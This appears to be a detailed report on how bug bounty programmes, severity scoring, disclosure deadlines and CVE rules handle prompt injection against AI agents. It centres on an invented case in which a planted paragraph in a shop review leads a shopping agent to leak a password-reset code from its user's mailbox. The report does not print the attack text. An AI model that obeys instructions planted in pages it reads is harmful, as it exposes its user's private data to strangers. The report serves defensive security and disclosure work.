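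One of Chrome's safeguards applies to the rucksack example. When the model generates a web address, Chrome checks that the address is already known and public, because a new one could carry private data. The paragraph on the review page contains an instruction to open a new address that ends in the stolen code. A researcher who got that address past the check would have bypassed a safeguard and leaked data without approval, so the finding should qualify.

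Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the version of Copilot for personal accounts and pays between $100 and $30,000. The largest awards go to older kinds of flaw, such as code injection. Prompt injection falls under inference manipulation, which pays up to $8,000. In its separate severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates an injection critical if it can steal another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name without the user clicking anything, and important if the user has to click.

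OpenAI pays less for reports of hijacked agents than for reports of conventional flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents, offers up to $7,500. The researcher must show a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a remedy. The security bounty can now pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, November 2026).

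| Programme | Result that qualifies | What the payment depends on | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI products | The attack changes a victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive data without approval | Type of harm and product tier | $20,000, or $30,000 for particularly dangerous exploits |
| Chrome's agent | The attack breaches one of the agent's security boundaries | The breach that the researcher demonstrates | $20,000 |
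| Microsoft Copilot | The attack steals another user's data or takes privileged actions in that user's name | Type of flaw, severity and completeness of the report | $8,000 for prompt injection, $30,000 overall |
| OpenAI safety bounty | An outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50 per cent of the time | Severity, consistency and proposed remedy | $7,500 |
| OpenAI security bounty | A conventional security vulnerability | Severity and impact | $172,000 |

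OpenAI lists third-party prompt injection under safety, in a programme that accepts problems even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. Its triage teams can move reports between its two programmes, so an injection that also bypasses an ordinary security control might qualify for the higher reward scale. Microsoft classifies third-party prompt injection as a security vulnerability and may rate it critical.

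### How often the attack must work

OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold excludes attacks that a criminal would find worthwhile. A malicious paragraph that worked on one visit in ten would probably still let an attacker rob some of a busy page's visitors, but a researcher who reported it would earn nothing. As models become more resistant, fewer findings will meet the threshold.

The threshold does protect the triagers who check reports. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 59 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and can't easily tell whether the reported success was rare or invented. Microsoft requires only that a flaw be reproducible on the latest version of the product, which leaves its triagers to decide how often an attack must work.

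The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. An attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, but about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts, so a researcher could repeat a short test until it passed. A fairer rule might accept a lower rate from a researcher who supplies logs of every attempt.

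### What a click is worth

Microsoft's programme can pay half as much for an injection that requires the user to click, $4,000 for one rated important instead of $8,000 for one rated critical. In the CVSS 3.1 example, the same difference changes the score only from 9.6 to 8.7. The user shopping for a rucksack doesn't click on anything the attacker made, so if the shopping agent were Copilot, the theft would probably be rated critical. The researchers who found EchoLeak called it a zero-click attack for a similar reason.

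SearchLeak fits the classification less well, because Microsoft rated it critical even though the victim had to click a link, which should have lowered the rating to important. Microsoft describes the classification as guidance, and it may have used its separate classification for online services instead.

The award also depends on how the flaw is classified. Microsoft pays $12,000 for a complete report of critical information disclosure, 50% more than for a critical prompt injection, and if a report qualifies for more than one award, it pays the highest. The theft of a password-reset code is arguably both. Microsoft calls SearchLeak an information disclosure vulnerability in its title for the flaw, so a researcher with a similar finding could reasonably ask for the larger amount.

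### How both sides can refuse the same report

Companies that run bounties for their websites commonly exclude content spoofing, open redirects and self-XSS unless the researcher shows further impact. Microsoft applies such a rule even in its Copilot programme, which pays for a redirect only if it combines with another flaw to produce something more severe.

Google's AI programme makes an unusual exception for injected HTML. SecurityWeek reports that Google will pay if the HTML stays on a Google-branded site, reaches other users and makes phishing convincing, and if the page carries no warning about user-generated content. The shop's reviews also stay on the site and reach other users, but shoppers know that customers wrote them. A shop with the same rule would probably refuse the report, because the rule depends on whether the text would fool a person.

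Suppose a researcher reports the review page to the shop. The shop replies that no script runs, it has lost no data, and the paragraph could only harm a reader who believed it. The researcher answers that a shopping agent would obey it. The shop doesn't control that agent, so it closes the report as low impact.

The researcher then writes to the agent maker, which could reply that the text came from a third party and that the shop should moderate its reviews. None of the three companies' published terms supports refusing a report on that ground alone. Parker names user reviews as a possible source of injections, and OpenAI's category covers third-party text by definition. Microsoft excludes flaws "based on third parties" only if they have no qualifying impact on its own service. Anthropic also fixed its browser extension after the ShadowPrompt report, although part of that attack ran through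 another company's CAPTCHA.

The agent maker is more likely to refuse for one of these reasons:

- The researcher showed that the agent read the paragraph, but not that any data left the mailbox.
- The attack worked in four of ten attempts, which is too few for OpenAI.
- The agent only recommended a different rucksack, which Google would probably treat as a content issue.
- The theft required extensive or unlikely actions by the user, which Microsoft excludes.
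- The company that uses the agent also built it. In a bounty event for invited researchers in early 2026, Microsoft excluded insecurely designed agents that its users had created.

Two more of Microsoft's exclusions could be hard for a researcher to contest. Microsoft may decline to pay for any category of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations", and it could apply that description to most prompt injections. It also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. If Copilot obeys the paragraph because of how the underlying model behaves, Microsoft could redirect the report to OpenAI. OpenAI's safety bounty is for its own agents, so the researcher might be refused a third time.

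Both decisions are defensible, because the shop should not have to pay for every weakness in software it has never seen, and the agent maker cannot investigate every odd sentence on the web. The researcher's best chance of a bounty is to show the agent maker a complete theft from a test mailbox. Even then, the flaw in the shop's filter remains, and researchers have no financial incentive to report it.

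### How bounty platforms grade AI findings

Companies often run their bounties through a platform, which supplies both the researchers and the severity scale. Barlow identifies two common types, CVSS and a six-point scale that runs from "none" to "exceptional". Intigriti uses CVSS for AI security findings but not for safety findings.

Huntr, a platform for flaws in AI and machine-learning software, publishes the full CVSS vector that the researcher and the vendor agreed during triage. HackerOne's public reports give a CVSS score without the full vector, according to *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), a study of severity in bounty reports. The full vector shows whether a score for an agent flaw includes harm to another system.

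Bugcrowd hosts both of OpenAI's programmes. A theft from one user's mailbox could fall into the second lowest of Bugcrowd's five severity levels, because it affects a single user and works only if the agent visits the page and has access to the mail. But OpenAI decides its own rewards, and its safety bounty lists this kind of theft as a valid finding.

### Paying for a demonstrated result

All three agent makers base payment more on what an attack achieves than on the text that starts it. This suits chained attacks such as SearchLeak, which combined three weaknesses and might have earned almost nothing if a programme had graded each one separately. Barlow recommends the same approach for safety findings, with customers rewarding the severity, repeatability and real-world exposure of the harm. A crude prompt with a serious result can then earn more than an ingenious one whose result the customer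 does not mind.

Paying for results encourages researchers to claim more than they have shown. Feng and colleagues describe a Huntr report about a web application that let users change their account's email address without entering a password. The reporter demonstrated the change but did not claim that an attacker could take over the account. The vendor and the reporter still agreed on a score of 8.1, which includes the impact of a takeover, while NVD scored the flaw 3.5.

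Either score is defensible. An attacker who controls an account's email address can often request a new password, so an experienced analyst would expect a takeover. But nobody had shown that the application sent reset messages to the new address or that no other check would block the takeover. A programme that paid by CVSS severity would have owed a high-severity reward under one score and a low-severity reward under the other. The score for the stolen reset code likewise depends on whether the attacker can use it.

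Paying for results can also put strangers at risk, because a researcher might try to prove that the review page is dangerous by posting the paragraph on the real site, where other customers' agents would read it. OpenAI requires anyone testing risks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, to follow the terms of any third party involved. Microsoft asks researchers to test with their own accounts and, where possible, to include "MSOBB" in the account name to identify the work as security research.

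A safer test uses a copy of the shop's page on the researcher's own server and a mailbox that contains an invented code. This is good evidence that the agent is vulnerable but weak evidence that the shop is, because the shop can reply that its real page might have blocked the text. The researcher could then post a harmless sentence on the real page to confirm that it appears unfiltered. Together, the two tests show both steps of the attack without endangering a customer.

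Companies can also arrange the testing themselves. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports about Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That was a small share of the more than $17 million Google paid across all its programmes that year.

### The flood of machine-written reports

AI tools have made it easy to write a plausible report, and several programmes changed their rules in 2026 as a result. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about product flaws through its programme for open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the decision to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had warned in March about reports of low-impact flaws and of flaws that did not exist.

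Other organisations had already reacted. GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one in July (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards work on widely used open-source software, had paused by May, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

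ThaiCERT reports that Google lowered its standard rewards for Chrome flaws but expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the previous year's record. Google now prefers short reports with a working demonstration and gives extra consideration to those that suggest a fix. A full chain of exploits against Chrome can still earn $250,000, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI raised its top reward in November and planned an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

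Microsoft now pays much less for weak reports. Until October 2026, it paid $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000 for a critical prompt injection, depending on the quality of the report. It now pays $8,000 for a complete report and $800 for an incomplete one.

These changes favour researchers who can demonstrate a whole theft over those who have found only the shop's unfiltered text. A language model can also easily write a warning that an AI agent "could" be hijacked through a review, and can do so for any website with a comment box. A busy triager may close such a report quickly, even if many shopping agents visit the page.

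### How language models misjudge severity

Companies could also use language models for some of the triage. Feng and colleagues tested how well models assign severity when they read the researcher's full report, whereas Jafarikhah and colleagues had given their models only the short descriptions from a vulnerability database. Full reports contain more evidence, but they also include the researcher's own account of how bad the flaw is.

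Feng and colleagues collected 4,281 public reports from HackerOne and Huntr. They tested eight models on 240 of the Huntr reports and treated the scores that vendors and researchers had agreed on as the correct answers. Each model received up to four kinds of prompt, some with a worked example or instructions to reason step by step.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct severity level, always answering "medium" | 39.17% |
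| Correct severity level, best model and prompt | 49.58% |
| Correct severity level, best model after extra training | 56.25% |
| Reports scored too high, across models and prompts | 45.4% to 91.0% |
| Reports wrong by two or more levels | 5.0% to 41.6% |
| Average error of the most accurate set-up | 1.58 points |

The figure for extra training is optimistic, because Feng and colleagues chose the training settings on the same 240 reports. The errors on low-severity reports matter more for the review page, because its human version scores 3.5, which is low severity. With a worked example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. To give a low score, an assessor must conclude that no worse attack exists, which a report rarely proves.

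From a close reading of four reports, Feng and colleagues identify three causes:

- **Possible harm counted as actual harm:** one flaw let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter added that this could lead to further attacks. Every model that gave a usable answer recorded a high loss of confidentiality, although the flaw disclosed no data.
- **Serious harm mistaken for a change of scope:** FIRST says that a Microsoft Word flaw that exposes all of a computer's system files leaves the scope unchanged. All eight models said that the scope changed.
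- **Missing facts replaced by the worst case:** the models often noted that a report was incomplete and then chose a higher value.

The third cause is harder to call an error, because FIRST's rule for software libraries has assessors assume the reasonable worst case. The agreed scores are also an imperfect standard, because researchers who gain from a high score helped set them. In the report about email addresses, a model that matched NVD's score would have counted as badly wrong.

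The eight models are old, and newer ones probably do better. Feng and colleagues also gave four reports to Claude Opus 5.5, which could run code and consult the CVSS specification. It calculated every score correctly, but it still scored the email case as if it led to an account takeover, giving it 6.1. A more capable model may be better at generating the next step of an attack, which is a disadvantage when the report contains no evidence for that step.

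Feng and colleagues then rewrote the four reports as a form that separates what the researcher showed from what they claimed. Opus 5.5 gave the new version of the email report a 4.2. The score was sensitive to wording, as an earlier version with an explicit statement that nobody had claimed a takeover got 2.4. The form could also make a model too cautious. A smaller model gave the file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 because the test had created a new file rather than replacing an existing one.

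The same form would suit a report about the review page. The test result in this version is invented.

| Field | Entry for the review page |
|---|---|
| Affected component | Review page, which the shop controls |
| Entry point | Review form, open to anyone who registers |
| Preconditions | An agent with access to its user's mail reads the page |
| What the attacker gains | The ability to address instructions to visiting agents |
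| What the test showed | On a copy of the page, the agent leaked a code from a test mailbox in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Claims, quoted but not scored | "Attackers could take over customers' accounts" |
| Facts not established | Which agents visit the shop, and what they can open |
| Evidence | A description of the agent's actions, without the text of the attack |

The shop's triager could score the fourth row and the agent maker's triager could score the fifth, and neither would have to accept the claim about account takeovers. But Feng and colleagues warn that a researcher who is paid more for a higher score also learns which field to exaggerate, so somebody still has to repeat the test.

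## Who should be told, and how long they should have

A researcher who has shown that an agent leaks the password-reset code still has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure and give the maker a fixed time to repair the flaw before they publish the details. The delay keeps the details from attackers during the repair, and the deadline stops the maker from putting the repair off indefinitely. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK advise suppliers to publish a policy for receiving such reports.

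### The usual deadlines

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, followed its *90+30 policy*, which gave a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch's release to publish the details, so that users had time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47, for example, became public on day 77. If there was no patch, the team published the details on day 90, though a vendor that was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

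In July 2025 Project Zero added an early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product and the deadline but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). It wanted to alert companies that build the vendor's component into their own products, because they often took a long time to pass fixes on to users.

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced the 90+30 rule with a policy called "Full X", under which the team publishes a flaw's details X days after the report, whether or not a patch exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team makes exceptions for flaws under active attack, details that others have already published, vendors that ask for publication, and rare hardware cases such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

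Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC, the coordination centre behind SSVC, allows 45 days before publishing a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if the threat is especially serious or attackers are using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

### Several parties and no complete repair

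These deadlines work best when a single maker can fix the problem with one repair. In the rucksack example, the shop could delete the planted paragraph, strip the formatting from reviews and hold new reviews for a moderator, all within hours. The agent maker can make the attack less likely to succeed, or require approval before anything leaves the mailbox, but cannot guarantee that a differently worded attack will fail.

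Repairs have taken much longer than a few hours. ForcedLeak took 42 days to fix, and the prompt link in the consumer version of Copilot took at least four months. In the ShadowPrompt case, the two companies' repairs came 35 days apart.

When a flaw needs several repairs, the parties can disagree about when it is fixed, and the 90+30 rule depended on that date. According to Silvanovich, Project Zero often had to contact a vendor several times about a single report to settle the date, and this was hardest for code that the vendor did not ship to users. Under Full X, the team still tracks repairs, but they no longer affect the publication date. This suits prompt injection because nobody has to declare an agent's weakness fixed.

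The researcher must also work out which companies to tell. Any agent that reads the page might obey the paragraph, but the researcher has probably tested only one or two, and the makers of the others may not know about the problem. CERT/CC could help, because before publication it informs trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable. However, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

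CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the severity is low, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. A researcher who submitted the review page with its score of 3.5 might therefore get no help, even though a coordinator is most useful when many companies are involved. It would be better to submit the demonstrated theft as the main finding and the page as the way the attacker reached the agent.

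Operators can often act faster than anyone else, since changing one setting can remove an agent's access to the mailbox. But nobody has a list of operators, so any warning that reaches them all will also reach attackers. An early notice like Project Zero's could solve much of this problem by naming the agent and advising operators to restrict its access to mail, without including the attack text. Attackers would learn little, because they already know that agents sometimes follow planted instructions.

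Publishing the full text of an attack on an agent carries more risk than publishing the details of an ordinary flaw. An exploit for a media player works only against people who use that player, and fewer are vulnerable as they update. A paragraph that fools one shopping agent might also fool another company's agent on a different website, and an attacker would only have to copy it. The general method is already public, so an advisory can explain what the agent did and which permissions it used without printing the wording. Other agent makers could ask the researcher for the text privately.

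### A timeline for the rucksack attack

Suppose the researcher notifies the shop and the agent maker on day 0. The shop changes how it handles reviews on day 1. On day 30, the agent maker releases an update that requires the user's approval before the agent sends anything from the mailbox elsewhere, and by day 55 most users have installed it. These invented dates let us compare three policies: one deadline for everybody, separate deadlines for the shop and the agent maker, and a short deadline once somebody has demonstrated an attack on an agent.

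| Policy | Shop's details public | Agent's details public | Timing relative to the agent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clock of 90 days | Day 90 | Day 90 | 60 days after |
| One clock of 45 days | Day 45 | Day 45 | 15 days after |
| One clock of 30 days | Day 30 | Day 30 | Same day |
| Separate clocks: 30 days after the shop's repair, 90 days for the agent | Day 31 | Day 90 | 60 days after |
| Short clock of 7 days after a demonstrated attack | Day 7 | Day 7 | 23 days before |

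A single deadline is the easiest to manage, because both companies know the date from the start. With a 90-day deadline, most users have the update well before the details are published, but operators who hear nothing before then leave their agents exposed for the first month. With a 45-day deadline, some users still lack the update when the details come out. Under the old 90+30 rule, the details would have been published on day 31 if the shop's repair counted as the fix, and on day 60 if the agent's did.

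Separate deadlines reflect how quickly each company can act, but the details are hard to publish separately. If the shop's advisory mentions AI agents, attackers learn about the route 59 days before the agent maker's details are due. If it describes only unfiltered text in reviews, the flaw looks trivial and operators have no reason to act.

A seven-day deadline gives operators the earliest warning, but it also gives attackers a working method for 23 days before the update exists. Project Zero used to set the same limit for flaws under active attack, where it is easier to justify because at least some attackers already have the method. A researcher's test on a private mailbox does not show that anyone else has it.

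A short deadline makes more sense for warnings than for details. The researcher could notify the main agent makers on day 0, publish a notice without the attack text on day 7, and release the details of both flaws together on day 60 or 90. The shop's severity score would not affect any of these dates.

### The argument over shorter deadlines

Silvanovich argues that language models have made long deadlines more dangerous. Several people, some of them malicious, are now more likely to find the same flaw before the deadline. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate each deadline.

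The risk of rediscovery is high for the review page, since an attacker needs only a review form and a persuasive sentence. The argument about patches is weaker for agents that run on the maker's servers, because attackers have no patch to examine. It applies fully to browser extensions and to open-source agents such as Browser Use.

Silvanovich also rejects severity as a basis for deadlines, because a severe flaw does more harm than a minor one but attackers are no more likely to discover it. By this reasoning, the page's low score of 3.5 does not justify giving the shop extra time. Project Zero would probably never report that page, though, because it reports only flaws with substantial severity and a demonstrated impact.

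Vendors gave Project Zero three objections to cutting the disclosure period immediately. They said attackers would get details of unrepaired flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might also repair a flaw with a close deadline before a more serious one with no deadline, and a vendor that expected to miss every deadline might stop trying to meet any. Partly for these reasons, Project Zero is shortening the period in stages. CERT/CC has long considered even 45 days "pretty tough" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

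The best argument for moving slowly is the workload of the people who make the repairs. At the CVE Program's online forum on AI-enabled discovery, held on 30 July 2026, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. Open-source maintainers tended to say automation had saved them little work. Daniel Larson of CISA warned that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check findings before disclosure deadlines. Stig Palmquist, who works with open-source maintainers, said the length of AI-written reports can make the valid ones harder to assess. The survey was informal, and the organisers called it a beta test, but a maintainer with a backlog clearly has less time to work on each report if the deadline is counted from the day of the report.

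Other evidence from the forum favours shorter deadlines. Chris Nims of Capital One said that engineers can spend more time debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take. About 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes by a person. This suggests that the shop may be able to fix its filter quickly, because the filter is ordinary code. The figure is less relevant to an agent maker that has to retrain a model or redesign how its agent asks for approval.

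### When an agent attack gets a CVE identifier

A CVE identifier lets operators look up a flaw even if they never see the researcher's post. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and many CNAs are the companies that make the affected products. The CVE Program does not set a disclosure deadline for CNAs.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) do not exclude hosted services. A CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. It should publish a flaw and assign an identifier if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry a tag saying so. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both received identifiers, although Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers.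 These provisions come from version 4.0, and some of the wording may have changed in version 4.1.0, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025.

There is less reason to give the review page's flaw an identifier. If the shop wrote its own review software and has already fixed it, nobody else has anything to install. But if the flaw is in a review plug-in that thousands of shops use, a single identifier would cover all of them, because they run the same code, and would help them find the fix.

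Under the 2024 rules, CNAs may treat "sociotechnical and other changes over time" as creating new vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's examples include encryption methods that became insecure as computers got faster. By the same reasoning, a CNA could conclude that injected text was harmless while only people read it and became a vulnerability once agents did. The provision is optional, but CNAs should lean towards assigning an identifier when they cannot reach a clear decision.

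The page and the agent would need separate identifiers, because each company can fix its own flaw independently. The number of identifiers for the agents is harder to determine. When several products are vulnerable because they use the functionality of another product, such as the same language model, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, they all share one. Agent makers can limit what a model that has been manipulated is able to do, which suggests that a secure way exists, so one paragraph on a web page could lead to a dozen identifiers.

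By contrast, since July 2026 Cisco has grouped flaws in its products that share a type of weakness under "umbrella" identifiers. An agent maker could group all successful injections the same way, which would save work, but operators would find it harder to tell which attacks a particular update had stopped.

CNAs have little specific guidance on prompt injection. The CVE Program's AI working group formed in August 2024, according to Zafran. The program scheduled a review of the group's first draft playbook for May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025). When the CVE Board discussed the draft that October, members still wanted precise guidance on distinguishing a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit. No final version seems to have followed.

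The general rules support part of the distinction the group was reportedly considering. Getting text past a filter does not normally count as a vulnerability unless the vendor explicitly claims that the product detects that pattern. Leaking private data has a clear security impact, and GitLab had already published a record of such a flaw in February 2025. The flaw, listed under CWE-1427, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private GitLab issue, and GitLab fixed it in three release lines.

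A useful test from NVIDIA is whether an identifier would help users find and fix a particular flaw or would only record that all models are open to a known kind of attack. The GitLab record passes because customers could install a fixed version. A record that a shopping agent sometimes obeys strangers, with no further detail, would fail. A record of the reset code theft would pass if the agent maker has something specific to fix, such as the missing approval step.

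Few records of this kind exist. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, involved AI. Two-thirds of those described conventional flaws in the AI supply chain, while attacks on AI systems themselves made up 0.52 per cent of all the records, or fewer than 700. Maugeri found more such records from 2024 onwards but thought some kinds of attack were still underrepresented. The figures count what CNAs have recorded and don't measure how common the flaws are.

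In an August directive, CISA described the CVE list as incomplete and told federal agencies to repair flaws that are missing from it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). An agency could therefore restrict an AI agent without waiting for a CVE record, provided it had heard about the attack some other way.

### AI companies as CNAs

Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA has called for AI companies to take a larger part in the CVE Program (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out how leading AI companies could assign identifiers to flaws they find in other organisations' products. The six-month pilot ends with a review. Participants must reproduce each finding, have a person check it and, where feasible, offer a fix or other remedy.

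An AI company in the pilot may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could not overrule Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company may assign an identifier and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. It must also notify the supplier before any public disclosure and avoid exposing unrepaired flaws where it can. Without those conditions, suppliers could have far less time than the usual disclosure deadlines allow.

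The CVE Program tells participants not to assign an identifier merely because somebody could configure a product dangerously. They should leave the flaw out if that configuration is unsupported or lacks "meaningful real-world security relevance". The program suggests asking a language model whether an environment that permits the attack is "guaranteed or even likely", which resembles the question behind the reasonable worst case in CVSS.

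The shopping agent should pass this test, because its ordinary job is to read strangers' web pages and its operator connected the mailbox to track deliveries. An experimental agent connected to a bank account with every safeguard switched off would probably fail. The shop's page is harder to judge, because the AI company would need evidence about which agents visit it. The advice should keep many speculative reports out of the catalogue, but it could exclude a new kind of attack until the dangerous set-up becomes common.

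The pilot gives low-rated flaws less protection before publication. The CVE Program requires participants to maintain a documented coordination process for medium and high vulnerabilities but does not mention low ones. Any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should still receive an identifier, whatever the severity. A participant that considered only the review page's human score might therefore publish the flaw with little coordination, even if the report explained how to rob an agent's user.

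### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had legal deadlines for telling European authorities about certain flaws. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives a manufacturer 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. A full notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. Under the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), manufacturers send these reports to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These rules do not set a date for telling the public.

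The duty to report a vulnerability depends on active exploitation, not severity. cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, defines active exploitation as reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A researcher's test on a private mailbox would not meet that definition, whether the flaw scored 3.5 or 9.6. Severity matters only for a separate duty to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, which requires a final report within a month.

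The law applies to "products with digital elements" on the EU market, so an ordinary shop's website is probably outside it. A browser extension or an agent that users install is probably covered, while an agent offered only as a hosted service is harder to classify. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duties also cover organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they help develop such products. Jones Day (2026) reports that the Commission published non-binding guidance in July and that the reporting duties cover products already on the market.

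If criminals used the review page to steal from people, the agent's maker might therefore have to report the attack within a day, while the shop would have no duty under this law. The maker's duty covers vulnerabilities "contained in the product", and an agent that sends a user's mail to a stranger would be hard to exclude, even if the maker argued that the page was at fault.

Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the 24-hour reporting period starts when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, even if it learns from a customer complaint or a press report. Neither the victim of the reset-code theft nor the shop is likely to alert the manufacturer, but it could discover the theft itself if it logs which pages its agent reads and which addresses it opens. Without such logs, it might never learn enough for the reporting period to start.
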